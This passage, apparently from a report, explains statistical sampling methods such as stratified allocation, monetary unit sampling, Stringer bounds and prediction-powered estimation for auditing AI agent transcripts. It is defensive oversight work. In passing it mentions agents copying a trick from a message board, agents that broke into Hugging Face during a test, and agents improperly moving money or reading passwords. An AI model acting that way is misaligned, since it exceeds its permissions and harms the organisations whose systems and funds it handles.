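The score can also help adjust the estimate after the reviews. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) considers studies in which a language model rates every item and people rate a random subset. The human ratings show how far off the model's ratings are, and the estimate corrects for that. The estimate remains valid even if the model is a poor judge, because the investigator knows each item's chance of being rated by a person.

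The number of human ratings saved depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can predict. Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without the model. With an R² of 0.70 and model ratings for 2,000 items, 65 human ratings give the same precision. Rating more items with the model lowers that number toward a floor of 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. With an R² of 0.10, the floor is 180.

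Kim also varies the share of human ratings between strata, which helps when the model rates some kinds of item much better than others. If R² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, this reduces the number of human ratings by up to 12.9% compared with a uniform rate. With 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is just over 2%. A bad division adds many more ratings than a good one saves. In an example with 500 items in each stratum and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design needs 94 human ratings, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. Another design with the same precision needs 195 because it concentrates them in the stratum that the model already rates well.

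Savings as large as those in Kim's first example are unlikely when problems are rare. In the worked case, the risk band has an R² of only about 0.09 in case A and 0.004 in case B. Even in the high band of case A, 80% of the transcripts are harmless, so the band is a weak predictor of any single verdict. By Kim's formula, the 500 reviews could fall to about 456 in case A and 498 in case B. A language model that caught 70% of problem transcripts and cleared 99% of harmless ones would raise R² in case A to about 0.17, but about 415 reviews would still be needed.

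Choi and colleagues got an even less favourable result for a different use of a judge. They used human verdicts only to measure the judge's error rates, then corrected its overall acceptance rate for those errors. Even if the judge were free, this method needed fewer human verdicts than a plain random audit in only six of 56 model-judge pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none of 56 on MMMU-Pro. Several judges accepted many wrong answers but looked accurate because most answers were correct.

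### What a clean band shows

If n random reviews of a band find no problems, the 95% upper limit on its problem rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 316 clean reviews, that is 0.94%, which gives the earlier limit of about 850 transcripts for the low band. If reviews catch only 70% of problem transcripts, the limit rises to about 1,200.

Small bands need special care because a few clean reviews look reassuring but are weak evidence. Suppose an organisation makes a separate band for 300 low-scoring runs that it considers important because the agent could move money, and reviews 12 of them. If all 12 are clean, the upper limit on the problem rate is 22%, so about 66 of the 300 runs could still contain problems.

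The upper limit on problem transcripts in the whole pool depends on the band with the lowest chance of review, because all the undetected problems could be in that band. If all 500 reviews were clean, the limit would be about 850 under the allocation of 316, 140 and 44, and about 600 under proportional allocation, the same as for a random sample. An organisation that mainly has to show that problems are rare should prefer proportional allocation, even though Neyman allocation gives a better estimate of the total in case A.

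The organisation should also not assume that the sum of the bands' separate 95% limits has 95% confidence. With three independent limits, the chance that all of them hold can be as low as 86%. Using 98.3% limits instead brings that chance back to 95%, but raises the low band's limit from 850 to about 1,160.

The estimated total can also look far too precise when reviewers find nothing in the low band. Since the true rates are unknown, organisations usually calculate the standard error from the rates that reviewers found, so a band with no findings adds nothing to the error. With 316, 140 and 44 reviews, finding nothing in the low band is the usual result in case A. The estimate then averages 380, with an apparent standard error of about 122 instead of 201. This result is less common in case B. If it occurs there and the upper bands produce their average number of findings, the estimate is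 140 and the usual 95% interval ends at about 300, although the true total is 590.

To guard against this kind of false precision, *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) always reports two intervals when it audits whether language models do better on a benchmark's published questions than on reworded versions. One interval uses the estimated variance and relies on a large sample, while the other holds for any sample size. Adapted to yes-or-no verdicts, the second would extend about 7,000 transcripts on either side of the estimate in the worked case, because it doesn't account for how rare problems are. It would be more useful to report the estimated total with the clean band's own upper limit, for example an estimated 380 problem transcripts in total and up to 850 in the low band.

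### Linked runs

A single cause can affect many runs, such as when one agent posts a trick on a message board and hundreds of others copy it. Reviewers will tend to reach the same verdict on all of these runs, so reviewing a second one adds less information than reviewing the first. How much this matters depends on how the organisation draws the sample and what it wants to learn from it.

If it draws transcripts one by one at random within each band, links between them don't affect the estimated number of problem transcripts in the pool or its standard error. But a team may prefer to review whole groups, since the background it learns for one run helps with the next. The sample then contains less information than the number of reviews suggests. If groups have m runs each, the effective sample size is approximately

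n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r measures how alike the verdicts within a group are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than verdicts from different groups, and 1 when they always agree. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect.

Suppose the team reviews 25 randomly chosen groups of 20 runs, or 500 transcripts. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the 500 reviews give about as much information as 48 independent ones. If r is 1, they give only as much as 25, so even if all 500 reviews found no problems, the upper limit on the problem rate would be about 11%, compared with 0.6% for 500 transcripts drawn separately. The team would learn more by reviewing one or two runs from each of many groups, unless the background reading for each new group takes most of the time.

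Links between failures also matter when the organisation wants to predict how an agent will behave next month. A random sample of 500 can describe this month's pool well, but if the problems all came from a few shared causes, the sample is much weaker evidence about runs with other causes. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, and failures are independent, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If the 17 contributions came from five teams, and each team's contributions all passed or failed together, the chance would be about 76%.

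Large incidents are also much easier to find than small ones. With 316 reviews in the low band, a single problem transcript has a 0.35% chance of review. If an incident left 1,200 transcripts in that band, about the number of agents on the message board in the Hugging Face case, the chance of reviewing at least one of them would be 98.5%. Counting the incidents that reviewers find would therefore overstate the share that are large. To estimate the number of incidents, the organisation should divide the usual weight of each problem transcript it finds by the number of problem transcripts in the same incident. This requires tracing how far each incident spread, which adds work after the review.

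## Sampling in proportion to what is at stake

In a count of problem transcripts, an agent that misquoted a delivery date counts the same as one that emptied a bank account. An organisation mainly concerned about damage can instead estimate how much was at stake in the problem transcripts. It assigns every transcript an exposure, a stated measure of how much harm the agent's actions could do, and makes each transcript's chance of review proportional to its exposure. Financial auditors have used this design since the early 1960s and call it monetary unit sampling or dollar-unit sampling.

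### Drawing dollars instead of invoices

An auditor often has to decide whether a recorded total, such as the amount customers owe a company, is too high. If every invoice has the same chance of selection, the sample consists mostly of small invoices, even when a few large ones make up most of the total. Monetary unit sampling instead selects individual recorded dollars at random. The auditor then examines the whole invoice containing each selected dollar, so a $10,000 invoice has a hundred times the chance of being examined that a $100 invoice has.

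The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan and presented it in 1963. Van Heerden had devised a similar procedure by 1961, but American accountants were slow to learn of it. Stringer wanted a method that would still work when a sample contained no errors, which is common in auditing. For such a sample, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and it gives the same false precision for a risk band with no findings.

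The method is now routine. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, lists monetary units among the possible sampling units and allows selection weighted by value. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Financial Audit Manual* (1992) had an appendix on drawing dollar-unit samples by hand, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) still includes example documentation for monetary unit sampling.

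### A selection step by step

Ten transcripts have a total exposure of $1 million, and the organisation can make four draws. It divides the total by four to get an interval of $250,000. It then picks a random starting point within the first interval, in this case $90,000, and moves up one interval at a time, which selects the dollars at $90,000, $340,000, $590,000 and $840,000. It uses a running total of the transcripts' exposures to find which transcript contains each selected dollar.

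| Transcript | Exposure ($000) | Running total ($000) | Selected dollars ($000) | Chance of review | Chance with large items set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 90 and 340 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 590 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 150 | 750 | | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 100 | 850 | 840 | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 60 | 910 | | 24% | 30% |
| 6 | 40 | 950 | | 16% | 20% |
| 7 | 25 | 975 | | 10% | 12.5% |
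| 8 | 15 | 990 | | 6% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 998 | | 3.2% | 4% |
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | | 0.8% | 1% |

The four draws select only three different transcripts because transcript 1 is selected twice. Its exposure is larger than the interval, so every starting point selects it at least once, and 60% of starting points select it twice. The second selection adds no information, so auditors take such items out of the list and examine them separately.

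Setting transcript 1 aside leaves $600,000 and three draws, so the interval falls to $200,000. Transcript 2 has exactly $200,000 at stake, so it is also certain to be selected. The last two draws cover the remaining $400,000, again at an interval of $200,000. The organisation now reviews four different transcripts, and the smaller ones all have a somewhat better chance of selection than before. It must keep the results for transcripts 1 and 2 separate from the rest, because those two represent only themselves, while the two drawn from the other eight represent that whole group.

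Two rules in the auditing standard are also useful for transcripts. If an auditor can't examine a selected item, for example because the paperwork is lost, and has no suitable alternative check, the item counts as an error. Likewise, an organisation that can't replay a selected transcript, perhaps because it deleted the model version, should count it as a problem when calculating an upper limit. Under the second rule, auditors can treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. A team that finds one strange failure in a small sample will be tempted to dismiss it as a one-off.

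### Partial errors and the Stringer bound

Many errors affect only part of an item. If a company recorded $100 for an invoice on which the customer owed $60, the error is 40% of the recorded amount, and auditors call that percentage the taint. For a transcript, the taint is the harm done divided by the exposure. If an agent could have moved $50,000 and improperly moved $20,000, the transcript's taint is 40%. Reviewers who give only yes-or-no verdicts effectively assign a taint of 100% to every problem, so their estimate measures the exposure of problem transcripts rather than the harm done in them.

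To estimate the total harm, the organisation multiplies the interval by the sum of the sampled transcripts' taints. Suppose transcript 4 has a taint of 50%, or $50,000 of harm, and the others are clean. With the original interval of $250,000, transcript 4 has a 40% chance of being sampled. The estimate is $125,000 if it is sampled and zero if it is not, so the average is the true $50,000. This is inverse-probability weighting again, with each transcript's exposure determining its chance of selection.

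Auditors usually need an upper limit more than an estimate, and many use the one that Stringer developed:

upper limit = total exposure × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) × t₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × t₂ + …].

Here u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the upper limits on an error rate after zero, one and two findings, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the taints found, from largest to smallest. With 500 draws and 95% confidence, u₀ is 0.60%, the same limit as for a random sample with no findings. If reviewers find nothing, the organisation can therefore say that harm is at most 0.60% of total exposure, even if every undetected problem destroys everything at stake.

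One finding with a taint of 100% would raise the limit to u₁, which is 0.95%. A taint of 40% raises it by only 40% of the difference:

0.60% + 0.4 × 0.35% = 0.74%.

A second finding would add at most 0.31 percentage points. Because these steps get smaller, multiplying the largest taint by the largest step gives the most cautious result. For a pool with $100 million in total exposure, the limit would be about $600,000 with no findings and $740,000 with the 40% taint. The best estimate in the second case is only $80,000.

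Like the earlier limits, these are too low if reviewers miss problems. The formula also requires that no transcript does more harm than its stated exposure, which is much easier to guarantee for invoices than for agent transcripts.

### How the limits perform when errors are rare

Neter and Loebbecke tested sampling methods in the 1970s on populations built from real audit data, varying the error rate. For one of these populations, they drew 600 dollar-unit samples of 100 and used the normal curve to calculate an upper limit on the total error from each sample. The limits should have held in 97.7% of samples. According to the National Academies, they held in 99.7% when one item in ten was wrong, in 61% when one in a hundred was, and in only 20% when one in two hundred was. That last rate of error is close to the 0.47% of case A.

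Normal confidence intervals become more accurate only slowly as samples grow. Frost and Tamura simulated equal-chance samples from accounts in which 1% of items were overstated. The true error was above the upper end of a normal 95% interval in 49% of samples of 100 items, 22% of samples of 400 and 14% of samples of 800, compared with the expected 2.5%. An organisation with 500 reviews should therefore not calculate its upper limit as the estimate plus two standard errors.

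The Stringer bound has the opposite fault, as it is often far higher than necessary. In simulations, it has nearly always held at least as often as its confidence level requires. But an auditor who relies on it may reject sound accounts, which leads to more sampling or unnecessary corrections. Statisticians have proposed several replacements, including a bound based on the multinomial distribution. It sorts taints into 101 classes, one for each whole number of cents lost per dollar, from 0 to 100. With 100 draws and one 25% taint, it gives a limit of 2.99%, compared with 3.38% for Stringer's. With no findings, both give 2.95%.

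Bayesian bounds can be much lower because they add the auditor's prior expectations about errors. One of them, with a prior that expects an average taint of 40%, gives 1.18% after 100 clean draws. Auditors can defend such a prior with decades of past audits. Organisations that run agents have no comparable record yet, so their low limit would depend mainly on a guess. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) analysed several modified versions of the Stringer bound for very large samples and concluded that they could not compete with the original.

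*Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) offers a newer alternative called empirical likelihood. This method applies different sets of weights to the observed taints and keeps every total that remains plausible under at least one set. The limit therefore reflects how lopsided the taints are, without assuming a normal curve. The paper compares this limit with the older ones on 10,000 simulated items, 2% of which contained errors, using 1,000 samples for each setting. Each limit should have held 95% of the time. The last two columns compare the average limit with a benchmark, the value that the estimated total stays below in 95% of samples.

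| Errors | Draws | Normal limit held | Empirical-likelihood limit held | Stringer bound held | Empirical-likelihood limit / benchmark | Stringer bound / benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taints of 10–30% | 100 | 89.7% | 98.3% | 100% | 1.20 | 3.89 |
| Taints of 10–30% | 500 | 91.9% | 96.6% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.93 |
| Mostly partial, one in ten total | 100 | 77.9% | 85.7% | 100% | 1.14 | 1.97 |
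| Mostly partial, one in ten total | 500 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 1.18 | 1.41 |

Empirical likelihood looks best in the simulations with 500 draws, but those samples contained about ten errors each. In case A, 500 reviews find between two and three problems on average, which is much closer to the number in the simulations with 100 draws. In those simulations, the new limit failed about one time in seven when a few of the errors were total losses.

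It also can't be calculated when reviewers find nothing. About 13% of the samples of 100 contained no errors, and Berger and colleagues left them out when calculating how often the limits held. An organisation that expects only a few findings should therefore use the Stringer bound and accept that it is too high.

Understatements, where the recorded value is too low, can also make the Stringer bound unreliable. Auditors sometimes subtract the average understatement found in the sample from the bound. When 2% of the simulated items were overstated and 10% were understated, this adjusted bound held in only 68% of samples of 500. Reviewers of agent transcripts can avoid the problem by never offsetting the harm in one transcript with a benefit in another.

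### Exposure in the worked case

Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts come from agents that can make payments, with an exposure of $40,000 each. The other 98,000 have an exposure of about $204 each. The payment transcripts account for $80 million of the total exposure and the others for $20 million. With 500 draws, the interval is $200,000, so each payment transcript has a 20% chance of review and each of the others about 0.1%. The table assumes that problems are equally common in both groups and that reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts.

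| | Equal chances | Chances in proportion to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of payment transcripts | 10 | 400 |
| Reviews of other transcripts | 490 | 100 |
| Problems found, case A / case B | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Standard error of exposure in problem transcripts, case A | $1.7 million | $306,000 |
| Same, case B | $1.9 million | $342,000 |
| Standard error of number of problem transcripts, case A | 306 | 670 |
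| Same, case B | 342 | 750 |

The true exposure in problem transcripts is $470,000 in case A and $590,000 in case B. Sampling by exposure estimates these totals more than five times as precisely as random sampling does. It doesn't use the risk scores, so it draws the same sample in both cases, and errors in the scores don't affect any transcript's chance of review. The precision differs slightly between the cases only because case B has more problems.

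However, the design is poor at counting problems. Each sampled ordinary transcript represents 980 others, so the standard error for the number of problem transcripts is more than twice that of a random sample. If all 500 reviews are clean, exposure in problem transcripts is at most about $600,000. But only 100 of those reviews are of ordinary transcripts, so the ordinary transcripts could still include up to about 2,900 problem transcripts.

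Sampling by exposure finds more problems than random sampling only if problems are more common where more is at stake, as they are in company accounts. The National Academies describe a study of 55 sets of customer accounts in which the median error rate was 2.4% when every item counted equally and 4.0% when items were weighted by dollar value. An accounting firm had supplied those accounts because they contained many errors, so the rates are not typical. Agents might show the same pattern if complicated, high-value tasks are harder to do properly, or the reverse if organisations watch their payment agents closely and neglect the rest.

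### What counts as exposure

Somebody has to decide what an agent's exposure is, whereas an invoice has its amount printed on it. The amount of money an agent can move is the easiest part to measure. For an agent that handles personal data, a natural measure is the number of records it can reach. For one that maintains computer systems, it might be the number of machines it can change. Harm that can't be undone should count for more than harm that can. If an agent deletes a file that has a backup, somebody spends an hour restoring it, but if it deletes the only copy, years of work may be lost.

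These measures need a common unit before the organisation can rank an agent that moves money against one that reads records. Suppose one agent can move $50,000 and another can read 10,000 customer records. If the organisation values each record at $1, the second agent's transcripts are a fifth as likely to be reviewed as the first's, but at $20 a record they are four times as likely. Only the ratios between exposures affect the selection, so doubling every exposure would leave the chances unchanged. The organisation should fix the dollar values before it draws the sample, so that nobody can lower an agent's exposure to keep its transcripts out of review.

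Exposure can be based on what an agent could have done or on what it did. Permissions are on record before the run starts, but if most agents have the same broad permissions, most transcripts get the same exposure, and the design becomes nearly an ordinary random sample. Actions separate the transcripts better. An agent that had access to a payment system but only drafted a letter would get a low exposure. However, a program has to identify each action from the log, and it can mistake a harmful action for a harmless one.

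A measure based on permissions can also be badly wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test, so this measure would probably have given their runs very little exposure. The safest choice is to calculate both measures and use the larger one.

Unlike invoices, exposures also overlap. If 1,000 agents can each empty the same $1 million account, their transcripts have a combined exposure of $1 billion, although at most $1 million could disappear. The upper limit is a percentage of combined exposure, so it would be far above any possible loss. The organisation can divide the $1 million among the transcripts, which gives a sensible total but makes each transcript look almost harmless. Or it can select transcripts by their full exposures and report the limit as a share of combined exposure rather than as a forecast of losses.

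### An attempt to put prices on agent transcripts

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates exposure from transcripts to price insurance against damage by agents. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or making a payment. It then rates the action on several scales, including how far the damage could spread and whether logs could prove that the agent caused it. Irreversibility matters most because the program multiplies the other ratings by it. Reading scores 0 for irreversibility, changing a file with a version history scores 0.10, sending an external message scores 0.80, a completed payment scores 0.90 and permanent deletion scores 1.

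The dollar amounts depend on the customer's circumstances. The average value at risk is $2,000 for a customer whose agents only look things up, $35,000 for a software company and $250,000 for a financial business. In one example, an agent takes ten actions to repair a program and then update a live customer database, with $29,200 at stake. Eight of the actions score zero. The database update has an irreversibility of 0.90 and accounts for most of the total score.

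An organisation could build a simple exposure measure from the same parts by multiplying the value at stake by the irreversibility of the most irreversible action. For the database example, that gives about $26,300. Using the highest irreversibility is safer than using the average, because hundreds of harmless reads would lower the average and hide one destructive step. The organisation should leave out the next step, in which Xu and colleagues multiply by an estimated probability of failure, because that would reintroduce miscalibration. Their score predicts failure only moderately well, with an ROC-AUC of 0.637 on 5,000 runs by coding agents.

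An expert checked the labels on 300 transcripts and accepted 295 without changes. This is weaker support than it appears, because the expert saw labels that were already filled in, and people tend to agree with an answer in front of them. The sample was also not random. It contained all 117 transcripts that the rules rated high-risk, 171 rated medium and only 12 rated low, so it hardly tested whether the rules underrate dangerous transcripts. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the estimated loss is marked as fully endorsed for only 54% of the transcripts and partly endorsed for the rest.

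Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check also didn't cover whether the dollar amounts were right. They based those amounts on public incidents because insurers have no published record of claims for damage by agents. Nearly all their real transcripts were coding tasks, and only 41 of 1,000 had the financial profile, where the largest losses would occur. Their labels are therefore more useful for sorting transcripts into a few broad levels of exposure than for setting precise review probabilities.

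### What escapes the sample

According to HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to a commercial audit program, monetary unit sampling works best when there are few errors (for example, in under 5% of items), more overstatements than understatements, and no items worth zero. Agent transcripts probably meet the first condition but can easily fail the other two.

An item whose value is understated has too small a chance of selection. Suppose 50 of the ordinary transcripts in the worked case, each with a stated exposure of about $204, came from agents that had each found a way to move $200,000 and had done so. The harm would total $10 million. A sample of 500 draws would miss all 50 transcripts about 95% of the time, and if it found no other problems, the organisation would report that harm was at most $600,000.

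The estimated total would still be right on average. If a sample included one of these transcripts, its taint would be about 98,000%, and it would add nearly $200 million to the estimate. That would offset the samples that missed it, but only over thousands of repetitions, which no organisation will carry out. This long-run argument doesn't apply to the Stringer bound, because the bound assumes that taints never exceed 100%.

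A transcript with zero exposure has no chance of review. IAASA's standard requires every sampling unit to have a chance of selection, but when the units are dollars, an item worth nothing contains no units, so auditors examine zero-value items separately. The scale used by Xu and colleagues would create many zero-value transcripts, because it gives zero to any run in which the agent only read data. That makes sense for an insurer that pays for damaged databases, but for an organisation worried about espionage, an agent that reads passwords or confidential files may be the most dangerous kind.

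Harm can also be spread over many small steps. A single run that puts $200,000 at stake is certain to be selected, because its exposure equals the sampling interval. If 1,000 ordinary runs each misuse about $200, the total harm is similar, but there is a 36% chance that none of them is selected when the list is in random order. Linked runs can also do more damage together than their separate exposures add up to. Xu and colleagues calculate exposure for each run separately and note that adding it up across sessions would need further work.

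If the organisation lists linked runs next to each other, such as all the runs that touched one customer's account, fixed-interval selection will pick at least one run from any group whose combined exposure is at least one interval. The 1,000 small runs have a combined exposure of about $204,000, so at least one of them is certain to be selected if they are listed together. This works only if the organisation knows which runs are linked. A fixed interval also makes the draws depend on one another, but the Stringer bound treats them as independent, so the limit is less trustworthy when the list has a strong pattern.

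A minimum exposure is the simplest protection against low and zero values. If every ordinary transcript in the worked case counted as at least $1,000, its chance of review would rise from about 0.1% to 0.28%, and reviews of payment transcripts would fall from 400 to about 225. The sample would still have an 87% chance of missing all 50 understated transcripts, and even a plain random sample would have a 78% chance. A minimum exposure gives every transcript some chance of review, but it can't make up for a large error in a small group.

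Putting the transcripts whose exposure is uncertain in a separate stratum is much more effective. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) lists sampling with unknown dollar amounts as a matter for consultation, so auditors have long regarded it as a special case. For agents, the stratum could contain runs with incomplete logs, unfamiliar tools or permissions that changed during the run. If it holds 1,000 transcripts, including the 50 dangerous ones, 100 random reviews within it would miss all 50 less than 1% of the time. If reviewers found nothing in the other 400 draws, those draws would still support a limit of about $750,000 for the rest of the pool.

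The exposure of the uncertain transcripts is still unknown after they are separated from the rest. If all 100 reviews in that stratum were clean, nearly 30 of its 1,000 transcripts could still contain problems. If each could move up to $200,000, almost $6 million would remain at stake, eight times the limit for the rest of the pool. The organisation could often reduce that figure more cheaply by finding out what those agents had access to than by doing more activation-based reviews.

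## Sampling in proportion to risk when the scores are wrong

Sampling by exposure ignores the risk score, so a bad score can't harm it. Sampling in proportion to risk makes each transcript's chance of review proportional to its score, so a transcript rated at 20% has ten times the chance of one rated at 2%. This is a compromise between reviewing the highest scores first and sampling at random, because suspicious transcripts get most of the reviews and every transcript with a score above zero has some chance. In the worked case, it is the least precise design for estimating the number of problems.

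### Twelve reviews for 90,000 transcripts

The claimed rates predict 9, 180 and 200 problems in the low, middle and high bands, so dividing 500 reviews in proportion gives the bands about 12, 231 and 257 reviews. Reviewers find plenty of problems this way, about 56 in case A and 15 in case B. But the standard error of the estimated total is about 840 in case A and 1,870 in case B, compared with 306 and 342 for a random sample of the same size. The 500 reviews therefore estimate the total about as precisely as 66 random reviews would in case A and 17 in case B.

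Nearly all of this error comes from the low band, where each review represents about 7,500 transcripts. In case B the band contains 450 problems, but 12 reviews miss all of them 94% of the time, and the estimated total then averages 140. In the other 6% of samples, each problem found adds 7,500 to the estimate. The estimates average out to the true total of 590, but no individual estimate is close to it.

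This design also makes estimates look far more precise than they are when the reviews in a band find no problems. In case B, the typical sample has an apparent standard error of about 60 and a 95% interval from about 20 to 260. In case A, the typical interval runs from about 210 to 550, which contains the true total of 470 only because the low band happens to hold just 90 problems. The exact upper limit reflects the uncertainty much better, since it allows for nearly 20,000 problem transcripts in the low band even after 12 clean reviews.

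Accurate scores would not rescue the design. Suppose every score equals the true rate, and let T be the true number of problems. Band h then gets n × N_h × p_h / T reviews, and the squared standard error is

sum over bands of N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h = (T/n) × sum over bands of N_h(1 − p_h) = T(N − T)/n.

A random sample has the same squared standard error, since N²p(1 − p)/n equals T(N − T)/n when p is T/N. Using the scores therefore makes the estimate no more precise, even if they are perfect, and makes it worse if they are overconfident.

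The design finds more problems than a random sample. But reviewing the 400 highest-scoring transcripts and drawing the other 100 at random from the rest finds even more, with a smaller standard error, in both cases. It finds about 80 problems in case A, with a standard error of 622, and 21 in case B, with a standard error of 751.

### Basu's elephant

The classic illustration of this failure is a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu. In *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971), a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years earlier, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample, so they agree to give Sambo a 99 in 100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a 1 in 4,900 chance.

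The draw selects Sambo, as expected. Inverse-probability weighting then multiplies his weight by 100/99, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

If Sambo weighs 3 tonnes and Jumbo 5, the estimate of the herd's total weight is about 3 tonnes when Sambo is drawn and 24,500 tonnes when Jumbo is drawn. The true total is perhaps 150 tonnes, and the average over all possible draws is still exactly right. The low band in case B is like the 49 elephants other than Sambo, because it contains most of what the organisation wants to measure but has almost no chance of selection.

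Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe a reply from the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, who proposed using the old records in the estimate as well. His estimate multiplies the herd's recorded total by the ratio of the chosen elephant's present weight to its recorded weight. If Jumbo had gained 10% in weight since the last weighing, the estimate would be the recorded total plus 10%, which is reasonable.

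Hájek's ratio leaves the estimate unchanged if the risk scores replace the old records. When 500 transcripts are drawn in proportion to their scores, each one's score divided by its inclusion probability is 389/500, where 389 is the total of all the scores. The 500 results always add up to exactly that total, so the ratio makes no adjustment. The method also works only with records that are roughly right, and the scores in the low band are wrong by a factor of ten or fifty.

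### Why the best probabilities follow the square root

Let y be the value a review would find in a transcript, here 1 for a problem and 0 otherwise, and let π be the transcript's inclusion probability. The transcript contributes y/π to the estimate if it gets a review and 0 if it doesn't. If the selections are independent, the variance of this contribution is

y² × (1 − π)/π,

which is close to y²/π when π is small. A problem in a transcript with a tiny chance of review therefore adds an enormous amount of variance. Nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain problems, but a transcript with problem rate p adds about p/π on average. The best design makes the sum of p/π over all transcripts as small as possible without exceeding the budget.

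As in the argument for Neyman allocation, shifting reviews cannot help once p/π² is the same everywhere, so π should be proportional to the square root of p. This rule is Neyman allocation applied to rare problems.

A transcript with four times the risk should therefore have only twice the chance of review. Four times the exposure, however, should mean four times the chance, because a problem with four times as much at stake has a squared value sixteen times as large, and the square root of sixteen is four. So an organisation that has both measures and wants to estimate the exposure in problem transcripts should make the chance of review proportional to exposure times the square root of risk.

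With the claimed rates, the square-root rule divides the 500 reviews into about 172, 243 and 85. The standard error is about 236 in case A and 488 in case B, which beats a random sample in case A but not in case B. The rule improves on risk-proportional sampling partly because taking the square root shrinks errors in the scores. In case B, the low band's score is too low by a factor of 50, but its square root is too low by a factor of only about seven. The rule still doesn't limit the harm a bad score can do, since a transcript with a score of zero has no chance of review.

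### Reserving part of the budget for uniform sampling

A floor, which is a minimum inclusion probability for every transcript, does set such a limit. The simplest way to create one is to spend a fixed share of the budget uniformly and the rest in proportion to risk. An even split gives the bands about 231, 138 and 131 reviews, and raises a low-band transcript's chance of review from about 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 390. The standard error is 219 in case A, where reviewers find about 29 problems, and 425 in case B, where they find about 9.

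The protection holds for any scores at all. If a is the share of the budget spent uniformly, band h gets at least a × n × N_h/N reviews, so its part of the squared standard error satisfies

N_h² × S_h² / n_h ≤ (1/a) × N × N_h × S_h² / n.

Without the factor 1/a, the right-hand side is the band's contribution to the squared standard error under proportional allocation. Summed over the bands, these contributions can't exceed the squared standard error of a random sample, because dividing the pool into bands removes the differences between bands from the error. The squared standard error of the mixture is therefore at most 1/a times that of a random sample. If half the budget is spent uniformly, the standard error is at most √2 times as large, or 41% larger. In case B this limit is 484, and the actual standard error is 425. The limit holds even if someone chose the scores to mislead the organisation.

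Spending half the budget uniformly is a convention, and the best share depends on the scores and the aim. Spending three-quarters uniformly lowers the standard errors in the two cases to 208 and 358, but the reviewers then find only about 16 and 6 problems.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, studied an earlier method that mixes uniform sampling with sampling that favors cases where a model is uncertain. The method's default is an even mixture. When they varied the mixture, using the method's public code and the same survey data, uniform sampling alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals. They found a similar pattern in two other real datasets and a synthetic one. The differences are small, and the survey comparison averages only ten runs. Their theory covers rules that choose a sampling probability without looking at the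 current case, so it doesn't prove that scores are useless. The results are still a good reason to test a score-based design against uniform sampling before adopting it.

A floor controls the variance, but it doesn't fix the usual confidence interval. With 231 reviews in the low band, reviewers find no problem transcripts there 79% of the time in case A and 31% of the time in case B. When that happens, the estimate still needs to be reported with the low band's own upper limit, about 1,160 problem transcripts.

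### Predicting every transcript and correcting the prediction

The correction that Kim applies to a language model's ratings also works for risk scores, whichever way the organisation chose the transcripts. The organisation turns the scores into a forecast f for every transcript and calculates

estimated total = sum over all transcripts of f + sum over reviewed transcripts of (y − f)/π.

The first part is the total that the forecasts imply. The second is an inverse-probability estimate of the forecasts' total error. On average it equals the sum of y − f over the whole pool, so adding the two parts cancels the forecasts and leaves the true total. This works however bad the forecasts are, as long as a transcript's own verdict doesn't influence its forecast and every transcript has some chance of review.

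Suppose a language model's forecasts for the 1,000 transcripts in the high band add up to 200 problems. The organisation reviews 50 of the transcripts at random and finds 8 problems. Each reviewed transcript represents 20, so weighting alone gives an estimate of 160. But the forecasts for the 50 reviewed transcripts happen to add up to 12 problems, instead of the expected 10. The corrected estimate is 200 + 20 × (8 − 12) = 120, which is below 160 because the sample had higher forecasts than the band as a whole.

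Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine learning researchers have recently called it prediction-powered inference. Sequential audits use the same idea, called control variates. In 2024, Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès combined it with score-based selection and called the result active statistical inference.

The gain depends on how well the forecasts distinguish between individual transcripts. In the worked case, every transcript in a band has the same forecast. If the organisation also fixes the number of reviews in each band, the correction exactly cancels the forecasts, leaving the ordinary stratified estimate. For a random sample, forecasts based on the claimed rates lower the standard error from 306 to 292 in case A but raise it from 342 to 349 in case B. Some later versions of the method estimate how strongly to rely on the forecasts, which limits the loss of precision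 when the forecasts are poor.

Corrected estimation also changes which transcripts are the most useful to review. The variance now depends on the squared forecast error instead of the squared value, so the best inclusion probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. If the true rate is p, that expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

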